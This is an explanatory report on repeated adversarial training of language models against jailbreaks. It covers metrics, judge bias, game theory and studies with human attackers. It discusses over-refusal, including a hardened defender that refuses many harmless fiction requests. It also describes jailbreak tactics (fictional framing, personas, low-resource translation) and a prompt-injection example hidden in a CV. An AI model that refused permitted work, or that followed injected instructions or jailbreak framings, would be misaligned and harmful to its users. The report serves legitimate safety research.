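# Repeated adversarial training against LLM jailbreaks: what each further round gains

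## How repeated adversarial training works and how its results are read

Developers use adversarial training to make a large language model harder to misuse. They search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to answer those prompts safely. One round is seldom enough, because the retrained model has weaknesses of its own, so developers repeat the process. This raises the questions of whether each round adds less safety than the one before it, and whether the added safety holds against attacks not used in training.

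### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and safety training

A language model starts as a text predictor with no particular tendency to refuse anything. Safety training adds that tendency by showing the model examples of good answers, including refusals. Developers often also use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new answers automatically. People wrote much of the hostile material used in this training. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early training of Anthropic's Claude involved over 100 crowdworkers and 42,000 prompts, and that the training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat involved more than 350 people.

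A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. The user may wrap the request in fiction, give the model a persona to play, or translate the request into a language that rarely appears in training data.

In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user and places the instruction in material the model reads while working for that user, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve the application. The user here is the recruiter, who has asked for nothing harmful and is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to language models not inherently distinguishing instructions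 from data.

Writers differ on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. A taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, classified it as "direct prompt injection", but the software developer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called this a misclassification. The distinction matters when reading results, because a successful jailbreak gets harmful help from a model, while a successful injection diverts the model from its task. Developers can run the same training cycle against both, but the success rate for jailbreaks does not indicate the rate for injections.

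### One round, step by step

A round begins with a choice of target behaviours, the harmful things the model should not help with. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which reports an experiment with an attacker model and a defender model, takes 96 of them from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. MART, an early system of this kind from Meta, started from about 2,400 prompts that its developers curated by hand and sorted by topic and attack style.

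Next, a person or a model writes the attacks. In MART, the attacker model receives a prompt that worked in the previous round and produces similar ones. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, give their attacker a harmful request and tell it only to rewrite the request while keeping its intent. It sees no examples of known jailbreaks and has to find its own by trial and reward. The attacker in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* writes 16 attacks for each of the 96 behaviours, or 1,536 per training job.

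The current defender answers these attacks, and a judge grades the answers. In all three systems the judge is a model, because people could not read that many answers in every round. The developers keep the attacks that worked.

Training the defender requires examples of how it should have answered. The simplest choice is a short refusal, which *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* pairs with the harmful answer the attack drew out. Markasserithodi and colleagues sample several answers from a partly trained defender at a high randomness setting, keep the best refusal, and have another model write one if the defender never refused. In MART, Ge and colleagues use the successful attacks to train the attacker, and train the defender mainly on prompts it has already answered both safely and helpfully. Too few answers met both criteria in the first round, so they put a safety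 instruction in front of the prompts and trained the defender on the better answers that resulted.

A defender trained only on attacks and refusals can learn to refuse everything, so developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers. CHASE takes these from Stanford Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and they make up a third or a half of the final training data (the paper gives both proportions). Ge and colleagues added no such data for their defender and relied on the helpfulness test instead. The defender's helpfulness scores fell by 3 to 4% between rounds 1 and 4.

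The developers then retrain the defender. They may also retrain the attacker so that it adapts to the new defender, which is called co-training. If the last round went well, the next one produces fewer successful attacks to train on. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of new attacks were succeeding, and they found it hard to collect enough training data for a fifth.

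### Three ways to retrain a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Trainers supply a prompt and the answer they want, then adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely. MART uses SFT to train both the attacker and the defender.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. This suits training against jailbreaks, where the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer.

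Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs a scorer instead of written answers. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, each output earns a reward *r*, and the trainers compare each reward with the group's average μ and its standard deviation σ. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, write the resulting "advantage" of output *g* as

$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

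where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks and a success earns 1. If 4 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

CHASE had that problem with its defender. The original model refused nearly every direct harmful request and complied with nearly every disguised one, so most groups contained almost no contrast. GRPO alone raised the defender's refusal rate on the disguised requests in its training set from zero to 48%, and Markasserithodi and colleagues added an SFT stage to make the refusals consistent. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that AdvGame's developers, who had built an earlier co-training system, preferred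 a DPO-style method because GRPO had proved unstable for them.

### Fresh attacks within a run, and whole rounds

Researchers call two kinds of adversarial training "iterated." One is inner-loop training, in which they generate new attacks at every step, or every few steps, of one continuous run. R2D2, for example, trains a model against nonsense suffixes that a search program finds. CAT perturbs the model's internal numerical representations of words rather than the words themselves. Each run produces one hardened model.

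Each round of round-by-round training produces a new defender that developers can save, test and release. This report looks at the sequence of defenders, because comparing them shows what, for example, round three added to round two. The distinction between a series of rounds and a single run is partly a matter of record-keeping. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between updating the attacker and the defender every N steps of a run. Such a run becomes a series of rounds if someone saves and tests the defender at each switch.

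*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses "iterative jailbreak" to mean a single prompt that an attacker refines over several steps against a model that stays the same. These steps are part of the attack budget (the attempts, queries or computation an attacker may use on one target) and are not rounds of adversarial training.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a defender is the attack success rate, or ASR. It comes in two forms. Per attempt, it is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. Per behaviour, it is the share of target behaviours for which at least one attack worked:

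$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{\text{behaviours with at least one success in up to } K \text{ attempts}}{\text{behaviours tested}}$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attempts that succeed, but most published rates give the share of goals for which an attack succeeded. Authors often leave the definition unclear.

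The chance of at least one success over many attempts can be much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. They also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in plain words, without any jailbreak. The model gave no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

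An attack can therefore look more effective just because it was allowed more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one. In repeated adversarial training, the number of attempts has to stay the same from round to round, or a change in the curve may only reflect a change in that number.

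The choice of judge affects the results as much. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. In one batch of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Training a model against a judge and then grading it with the same judge can inflate the measured gain. In MART, four rounds cut the share of unsafe answers on a fixed test set from 31.4% to 4.8%, as scored by the reward model that had also selected the training data. Human annotators given the same task found a drop from 17.2% to 8.0%. The model improved by both measures, but the cut was about 85% by the reward model's scores and about 54% by the annotators'.

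### The StrongREJECT score

A yes-or-no verdict discards the difference between a vague answer and a detailed one. The StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, keeps it. A judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. With those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula comes to

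$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating for both qualities, because it helps an attacker no more than a refusal would. Ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.625, and two ratings of 5 give 1.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's scores with the median ratings of five human labellers on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT overrated the attacks by about 0.01 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found that StrongREJECT again agreed well with human labels, though a method called JADES did better. These results apply to particular versions of the judge, however, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that they may not hold when researchers use a different model as the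 judge.

Studies usually report the average score over many prompts. An average of 0.2 could come from one fully harmful answer in five or from a little help in every answer, so it is not the same as an ASR of 20%.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the obvious way for a defender to look safer than it is, so safety results should be reported with the rate at which the model answers harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues discourage over-refusal during training by rewarding the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests.

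What such a check can detect depends on which harmless requests it uses. After one round of CHASE, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests worded to resemble dangerous ones, it complied with only 44.4%. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 8% of those that put alarming words in a safe context such as a game or a story. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the attacker's reliance on fictional framings, which trained the defender to treat fiction as suspicious. They consider the trade-off worthwhile, but it is a real loss for anyone who uses a model to write stories, and the Alpaca test alone would not have revealed it.

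### Current attacker, old attacker, fixed benchmark

An ASR also depends on which attacks the defender faces. After a round, researchers can test the new defender against the current attacker, which may have just retrained against it. They can also replay an earlier attacker's attacks or use a fixed benchmark. The ASR can fall on one of these tests without falling on the others.

In MART's second round, for example, the success rate of newly generated attacks rose from 29.74% to 31.89%, while the rate of unsafe answers on the fixed test set fell from 15.43% to 10.11%. The defender had improved, but the attacker had improved slightly more. Judged only by the success rate of new attacks, the round would have looked like a failure.

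The divergence is wider in CHASE. Over three rounds, the current attacker's ASR rose from 51% to 62% to 76%, while the average StrongREJECT score of five attack methods not used in the defender's training fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115. The attacker's own StrongREJECT score also fell, from 0.47 to 0.22, because its later successful attacks produced vaguer and less convincing answers.

Good results on the collected attacks are even weaker evidence. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), by rounds 8 to 12 the defender favoured the refusal more strongly than the original model did in every recent training pair checked. Yet 57 to 65% of the current attacker's training attacks succeeded in the last two rounds. An attacker facing a defender that never trained had about the same success rate, 51 to 67%. The comparison rests on a single run, and the defender's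 training was light, at about 12 optimisation steps per round, so heavier training might have produced a different result.

If the attack success rate (ASR) against the current attacker falls, the defender may have become more robust, or the attacker may be producing only a few kinds of attack that the defender has learned to resist. Distinguishing between these explanations requires extra tests, such as trying attack methods that were kept out of training.

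### Absolute and proportional gains

Whether returns diminish depends on how the gains are measured. Suppose a defender starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% per attempt, and three rounds of training lower it to 20%, 10% and 5%. The gains shrink from 20 percentage points to 10 and then 5, but every round removes half of the attacks that still worked, so the proportional gain is constant.

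The results change again if the attacker can try more than once. The last column below assumes ten independent attempts at each behaviour, all with the same chance of success.

| Defender | ASR per attempt | Gain in points | Share of remaining successes removed | ASR per behaviour, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – | 99% |
| After round 1 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 89% |
| After round 2 | 10% | 10 | 50% | 65% |
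| After round 3 | 5% | 5 | 50% | 40% |

Measured per behaviour, the gains grow each round, from 10 to 24 to 25 points. An attacker's average number of tries per success also rises by more each round, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and then 20. Whether returns diminish depends on the scale, and the right scale depends on the use. For an operator who expects a fixed number of one-off attempts, the point drop in the per-attempt success rate is more useful, since it translates directly into harmful answers avoided. Against a persistent attacker with a script, the number of tries is the better guide.

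In the CHASE series, the average StrongREJECT score on attacks from outside training fell from 0.479 in the untrained model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the first, second and third rounds. The drops were 0.207, 0.110 and 0.047, each about half the one before. As a share of the score remaining before each round, they were 43%, 40% and 29%. Markasserithodi and colleagues instead measure the total reduction since the start, which grew by 23 percentage points in the second round and 10 in the third. They read the shrinking gains as a sign of convergence. But as a share of the remaining score, the second round's reduction was nearly as large as the first's, so only the third round suggests a slowdown.

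Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes distort the proportional scale most when the ASR is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

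If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes, true success rates of 40, 20, 10 and 5% over successive rounds are measured as 39, 22, 13.5 and about 9%. The true rate halves each round, but the measured rate falls by 44%, 39% and 31%, a slowdown caused entirely by the judge's errors. This pattern resembles the CHASE figures but isn't evidence about them, because CHASE reports graded scores, not an ASR. Further training could never bring the measured rate below 5%, because this judge would still count 5% of attacks as successes against a defender that never failed.

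## What theory predicts for repeated rounds

The CHASE gains shrank over three rounds, and theory offers more than one explanation. Developers may have fixed the common weaknesses early, leaving rare ones that take longer to find. The defender may also lose old protections as it learns new ones. These explanations lead to different predictions about later rounds, and both start from the objective that adversarial training optimises.

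### The min-max objective

The usual formal statement comes from research on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{w}\;\operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)}\;\max_{d\,\in\,\mathcal{S}}\;\mathrm{loss}(w,\;x+d,\;y)$$

Here *w* is the network's weights, *x* is an image from the data and *y* is its correct label. The loss is high when the network gets the label wrong. The attacker adds a change *d* to the image, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes. In these experiments, 𝒮 contained every change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them in 1939.

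For a language model, *x* is a harmful request and 𝒮 is the set of ways to rewrite it. The objective depends on the worst rewriting of each request, whereas a per-attempt ASR averages over only the attacks someone tried.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no attack in 𝒮 works, but attacks outside 𝒮 might still. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened network on handwritten digits. It kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran, but its accuracy fell sharply when they allowed changes slightly larger than those used in training.

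The guarantee also requires solving, or nearly solving, the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps that each raise the loss. On each of five test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and always ended at a similar loss, which suggested that much more damaging changes would be hard to find. Networks trained against a faster attack, which takes a single large step, learned to resist it but had no robustness against PGD. Searching for jailbreak prompts is harder, because text is discrete and attackers cannot move smoothly from one prompt to a slightly more effective one, so a more effective prompt may still exist when their search fails.

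A small network trained against PGD attacks sometimes assigned every image to the same class. The language-model equivalent is a defender that refuses every request.

### Why alternating training can cycle

In round-by-round training, the attacker finds the best attack on the latest defender, the defender finds the best response to that attack, and the cycle repeats. Game theorists call this alternating best response. It does not solve the min-max problem directly, and it is not guaranteed to converge.

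*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a very simple defender, a linear classifier that adds up weighted features to choose between two classes, +1 and −1. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3 in either direction. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the class +1 average from 0.1 to −0.2. After retraining on the shifted data, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the class +1 average from 0.1 to 0.4, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again.

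With enough of these fragile features, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges. Balcan and colleagues show that the game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and that the classifier at equilibrium ignores every feature the attacker can flip. A defender can reach a robust classifier by accounting for the attacker's response to each set of weights it considers. Alternating training fails because the defender optimizes only against the last attack.

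A language model has far more capacity than a linear classifier to learn several defences at once, so the proof does not apply to it. The model can still cycle if it forgets earlier defences. Suppose jailbreaks come in two styles, fictional framing and translation, and the defender trains only on the style the attacker has just used. In the invented figures below, training lowers the ASR per attempt to 10% for that style and lets it rise back to 60% for the other.

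| Round | Style used in the round | Its ASR before training | Its ASR after training | Other style's ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fiction | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | Translation | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | Fiction | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Each round cuts the success rate of its own attacks by 50 points. But an attacker who switches style after any round still succeeds 60% of the time, so the defender is no safer after round 3 than after round 1. Rerunning the fiction attacks on the round 2 defender would reveal the problem.

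### Archives and populations of opponents

The simplest remedy is to keep an archive of the successful attacks from every round and mix them into later training data. If a defender trained on both styles can hold each to 15%, the worst case in the example falls from 60% to 15%.

An archive of attack prompts becomes less useful as the defender changes. The prompts worked on earlier defenders, but the current one may refuse nearly all of them for superficial reasons, such as a phrase they share. The attacker that wrote them might still find a variant that works. If developers keep the attacker models as well as the prompts, they can train against a population of opponents that can write new attacks.

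In fictitious play, the oldest of the population methods, each player responds to the opponent's whole record of past moves instead of only the latest move. Once the attacker has used both styles, a defender following this rule prepares for both. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) with finitely many strategies, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium.

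The guarantee covers the average strategies, not the latest ones. Balcan and colleagues cite research on a related family of learning methods in which average play approaches equilibrium while the players' actual moves keep cycling. This matters because developers normally release the last defender in a series. If no single model could resist both styles, the equilibrium would be to keep a fiction-trained and a translation-trained defender and pick one at random for each conversation, so that either style succeeds 35% of the time. Releasing only the latest model would leave the 60% weakness in place.

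The double oracle method builds up a population step by step:

1. Start with a few attackers and a few defenders, and test every attacker against every defender.
2. Work out the equilibrium for this small game, usually a random mixture on each side.
3. Find the best possible response to each side's mixture, searching all strategies and not only those in the population.
4. Add these responses to the population and repeat, stopping when neither side can improve.

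In the two-style game, the method might first reach the random mixture, which has a 35% ASR. If some possible defender holds both styles to 15%, step 3 finds it and the ASR drops to 15%. In a finite game the method always ends at an equilibrium, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first.

Nobody can search all language models for the best response, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker or defender against the current mixture. The method stops when training finds no improvement, which may only mean that the training was too short. It also requires a lot of testing, since ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairings, but the results double as a cross-evaluation of the whole series.

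### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Self-RedTeam is a co-training system in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender at equilibrium in an idealised version of this game would answer every prompt safely.

In that version, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores at least 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

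The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt draws an unsafe answer. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score must be −1 or lower. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, and at equilibrium neither player can gain by switching strategies. Therefore no prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium.

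"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the reward model misses. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas deployed models usually sample their answers. Suppose 10% of the answers to some prompt are unsafe and score −1, while the other 90% score 0.5, for an average of 0.35. An attacker who can hold the average to 0 with other prompts has no reason to use this one, and the defender loses nothing in the game by not fixing it. Both players can therefore be at equilibrium even though a user who repeats the prompt will probably get a harmful answer within about ten tries.

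The theorem as stated applies only at equilibrium, so it guarantees nothing if training stops short of that. Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that it also does not guarantee that training will converge to an equilibrium. They stopped their runs at 200 steps, and one of the resulting models still gave harmful answers to 32% of the prompts in a public set of jailbreaks.

A weaker guarantee is easy to derive for a simpler scoring rule that gives −1 for every unsafe answer and 0 for every safe one. Suppose neither the defender nor the attacker could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The defender could raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, so the current score must be at least −ε. The attacker can't lower it by more than another ε with any single prompt. The chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most 2ε on any prompt, or 10% if ε is 0.05. However, ε is hard to know because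 it depends on the best possible attacker. When training levels off, developers learn only that their own attacker has stopped improving, which a poor attacker may do early.

The guarantee does not cover prompts that the attacker cannot or does not write. Self-RedTeam's actual reward includes terms, outside the zero-sum game, for keeping to a set format and preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which strategies each player may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits, just as the guarantee for image classifiers covers only changes in 𝒮. If the attacker never writes in cipher, the defender can be at equilibrium and still comply with a harmful request written in cipher. In practice, even more prompts may go uncovered, because trained attackers often settle on a few of the strategies they could use.

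Liu and colleagues hold that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game, but the proof's contradiction depends on a defender that refuses everything, and their limits rule that defender out by forbidding it to refuse harmless requests. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest safely could replace it. That assumes the model can recognise a harmful request in disguise, and jailbreaks succeed largely because models often cannot.

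### Shrinking gains without an adapting attacker

These game-theoretic results describe where training might end, but not how fast it gets there. A simple model of finding and fixing jailbreaks does give a rate. In that model, each round gains less than the one before, even if the attacker never changes.

Suppose a defender has a number of separate failure modes, and a single attack attempt hits mode *i* with probability *pᵢ*. Attempts are independent, each hits at most one mode, and every hit succeeds. In each round the developers make *n* attempts and fully repair every mode they hit, without creating new ones. Mode *i* escapes all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*, and escapes *t* rounds with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)^(*nt*). As long as it survives, it adds *pᵢ* to the ASR per attempt. The expected ASR after *t* rounds is therefore

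$$\mathrm{ASR}(t)=\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{nt}$$

The example in the table uses invented numbers: 10 common modes at 2% each, 100 uncommon ones at 0.1% each and 1,000 rare ones at 0.005% each, with 100 attempts per round. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| After round | From common modes | From uncommon modes | From rare modes | Total ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
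| 1 | 2.7% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

The ASR falls by 18.3 points in round 1, 3.2 in round 2 and 1.1 in round 3. The proportional reductions also shrink, from 52% to 19% to 8%. Round 1 removes most of the common modes, and 100 attempts rarely hit any particular one of the others. Halving the 12.4% ASR that remains after round 3 would take about 15 more rounds.

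The proportional gains shrink because the modes differ in probability. If they were equally likely, each round would remove the same share of what was left. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gives some indirect support for unequal probabilities. It fits the success probability with a Beta distribution, which lets the probability vary. Those models did not change between attempts, so the study does not test what happens after repairs.

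In this model, the amount repaired depends only on the total number of attempts, *nt*, so three rounds of 100 attempts repair as much as one round of 300. Developers whose curve has flattened could therefore make ten times as many attempts in the next round to test whether the gains were small only because the remaining modes are rare. If so, the larger search should find many more of them.

Real training can progress faster or slower than the formula predicts. An attacker that learns will concentrate on whatever still works and so find rare modes sooner, and a repair may also protect against related attacks that nobody has tried yet. But repairs can fail, and later training can undo them. The formula also leaves out the attacker's retraining, so it cannot produce a rise in ASR from one round to the next, like the small one in MART's second round.

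Brady, Anderson and Ball described a similar pattern in software reliability in 1999. They argued that the failure rate of a large program under test falls roughly as one over the total testing time, because testers remove the bugs that appear often and leave a long tail of rare ones. The failure-mode model gives the same law if the modes are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many between 0.1% and 1%, for example, as between 0.01% and 0.1%. If *T* is the total number of attempts, a mode with probability *p* contributes about *p*·e^(−*pT*) to the remaining ASR. This contribution is greatest when *p* is 1/*T*, because developers have probably repaired much more common modes and much rarer ones add little. The remaining ASR therefore comes mainly from modes with probabilities near 1/*T*, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*.

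Under this law, developers need as many further attempts to halve the ASR as they have made so far. With rounds of equal size, the second round removes 50% of the remaining ASR, the third 33% and the fourth 25%. In the table's illustration, the ASR declines even more slowly over the first rounds because rare modes make up so much of the total.

### Can training remove every jailbreak?

In the failure-mode model, the ASR eventually approaches zero because there is a finite number of modes to repair. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring out bad behaviour even after it has been reduced to a low level.

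They describe the model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ with weight α and a well-behaved component P₊ with weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α small. A prompt *s* changes the weights, however, because the model continues the text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

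The main assumption is that the components are distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the ill-behaved component, each further sentence raises the logarithm of the second fraction by more than a fixed amount β on average, however long the text already is. A long enough prompt then makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋ alone, however small the starting weight of P₋, as long as it is above zero.

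By a rough calculation from these definitions, the odds become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If α is one in a million and β is 1, that is about 14 sentences. Cutting α to one in a billion raises the number to about 21. If each round divides α by the same factor, each round adds only a fixed number of sentences to the attack. The training might also raise β, which would help the attacker. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour more distinguishable. If β rose to 1.5 while α fell to one in a billion, the attacker would again need about 14 sentences.

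They extend the result to models with a protective instruction at the start of the prompt, to conversations in which each user message is short, and to systems that generate several answers and return the best-behaved one. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, prompts they built using the method in the proof produced bad behaviour.

The theorem's assumptions may not hold after adversarial training, which can teach a model to treat a long run of hostile text as a reason to refuse. More hostile text would then stop favouring the ill-behaved component, and the theorem would no longer apply. An attack is also impossible in practice if it needs a longer prompt than the model can read. These results do not cover a separate filter that can withhold every answer, because choosing the best of several answers still means returning one.

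The theorem is compatible with the fixed-answer form of the Self-RedTeam result, because a defender that never gives an unsafe answer has no ill-behaved component for an attacker to bring out. Neither proof settles the disagreement over whether training can produce such a defender.

*Mission Impossible* (2024), a later impossibility result, changes the assumptions by allowing a prompt to shift the model's output only a bounded distance towards harmful answers. It still concludes that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it counts a prompt as a jailbreak if its chance of producing a harmful answer passes a very small threshold. An attacker might therefore have to send a "successful" prompt many times to get a harmful answer. Developers could greatly increase the number of attempts needed without contradicting the theorem.

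*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) makes a different kind of argument, based on the conflict between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. It treats the model as an analytic function, a very smooth function whose values on any small region determine its values throughout the connected region around it. A model that exactly met the requirement for harmful inputs would have to follow the same rule for harmless ones, where the requirement is different, so no setting of the weights can meet both exactly. However, polynomials are also analytic, and on a closed, bounded region they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect model of this kind but sets no lower limit on its errors.

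## Studies with human attackers over several rounds

The failure-mode model leaves out attackers who notice what works and change their approach, as people readily do. Four studies published from 2019 to 2023 used human attackers. Their defending models were far weaker than current ones, so the studies are now of historical interest. Three hardened classifiers (models that sort text into categories), so their attackers were trying to get a wrong label rather than harmful help. The fourth, Meta's work on Llama 2, hardened a chatbot against prompts that draw out harmful answers.

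### Rounds against an offensive-language filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, to spot offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would label safe. They saw only its verdict on each message and had two tries to earn each of five points. Once a round had produced 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and all the earlier data. From round 2, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one labeled it safe.

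The task changed after three rounds. In round 4, the workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a standalone message, and they produced 3,000 messages.

| Round | Latest classifier | Messages that passed the original | Messages that passed both | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 74.3% | 74.3% | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 75.8% | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 83.2% | 18.3% | 1.60 |
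| 4 (conversation) | Retrained three times | 94.5% | 76.8% | 2.89 |

The third column works as a control. The share of messages that passed the original classifier rose, whereas it would have fallen if the workers had tired or run out of ideas. Their scores therefore fell in rounds 2 and 3 because the classifier had improved. The first retraining cut the share of messages that passed both classifiers by 43 percentage points, or 58%, and the second cut it by 13 points, or 41%. The second gain was smaller by both measures, but two gains are too few to establish a trend.

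Round 4 undid much of the progress because the attacks were now replies, which the classifier had never trained on. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as a reply to someone who asks about hurting themselves. Both the pass rate and the workers' average score rose, but the size of the setback is uncertain because the two figures don't match. With two tries at a 76.8% pass rate, workers should have averaged about 4.7 points out of 5, but they averaged 2.89. The same calculation comes close to the actual scores in the first three rounds.

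Each retraining also made the classifier's flags less accurate. Of the ordinary Wikipedia comments the original classifier flagged, 85% were actually offensive. That share fell to 79%, 73% and 71% over the three retrainings. This is a classifier's version of over-refusal, and some of the added robustness may have come from flagging more messages.

### Twenty rounds on a reasoning task

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a task unrelated to safety. Their model, RoBERTa-large, classified whether a sentence followed from a given paragraph. Online workers wrote sentences about ten fixed paragraphs and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model, if other workers confirmed the correct answer. Each round took about a day and produced 550 sentences. After each round, Wallace and colleagues trained the model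 further on all the sentences collected so far.

Two other groups worked in parallel, one attacking a model that never changed and the other writing sentences with no model to fool. Over the 20 rounds, workers fooled the unchanging model at a roughly steady rate and the updated model less and less often, so changes in their skill or energy cannot explain the improvement.

Wallace and colleagues stopped at round 20 because accuracy on held-out validation data had begun to level off. On a separate test that experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs, the final model scored 84.4% and people scored 93.2%, so the model still had many errors to fix. The 20 rounds improved its accuracy on those paragraphs, but on HANS and part of MNLI, two public tests that use other texts, it did about as well as the model they had started with.

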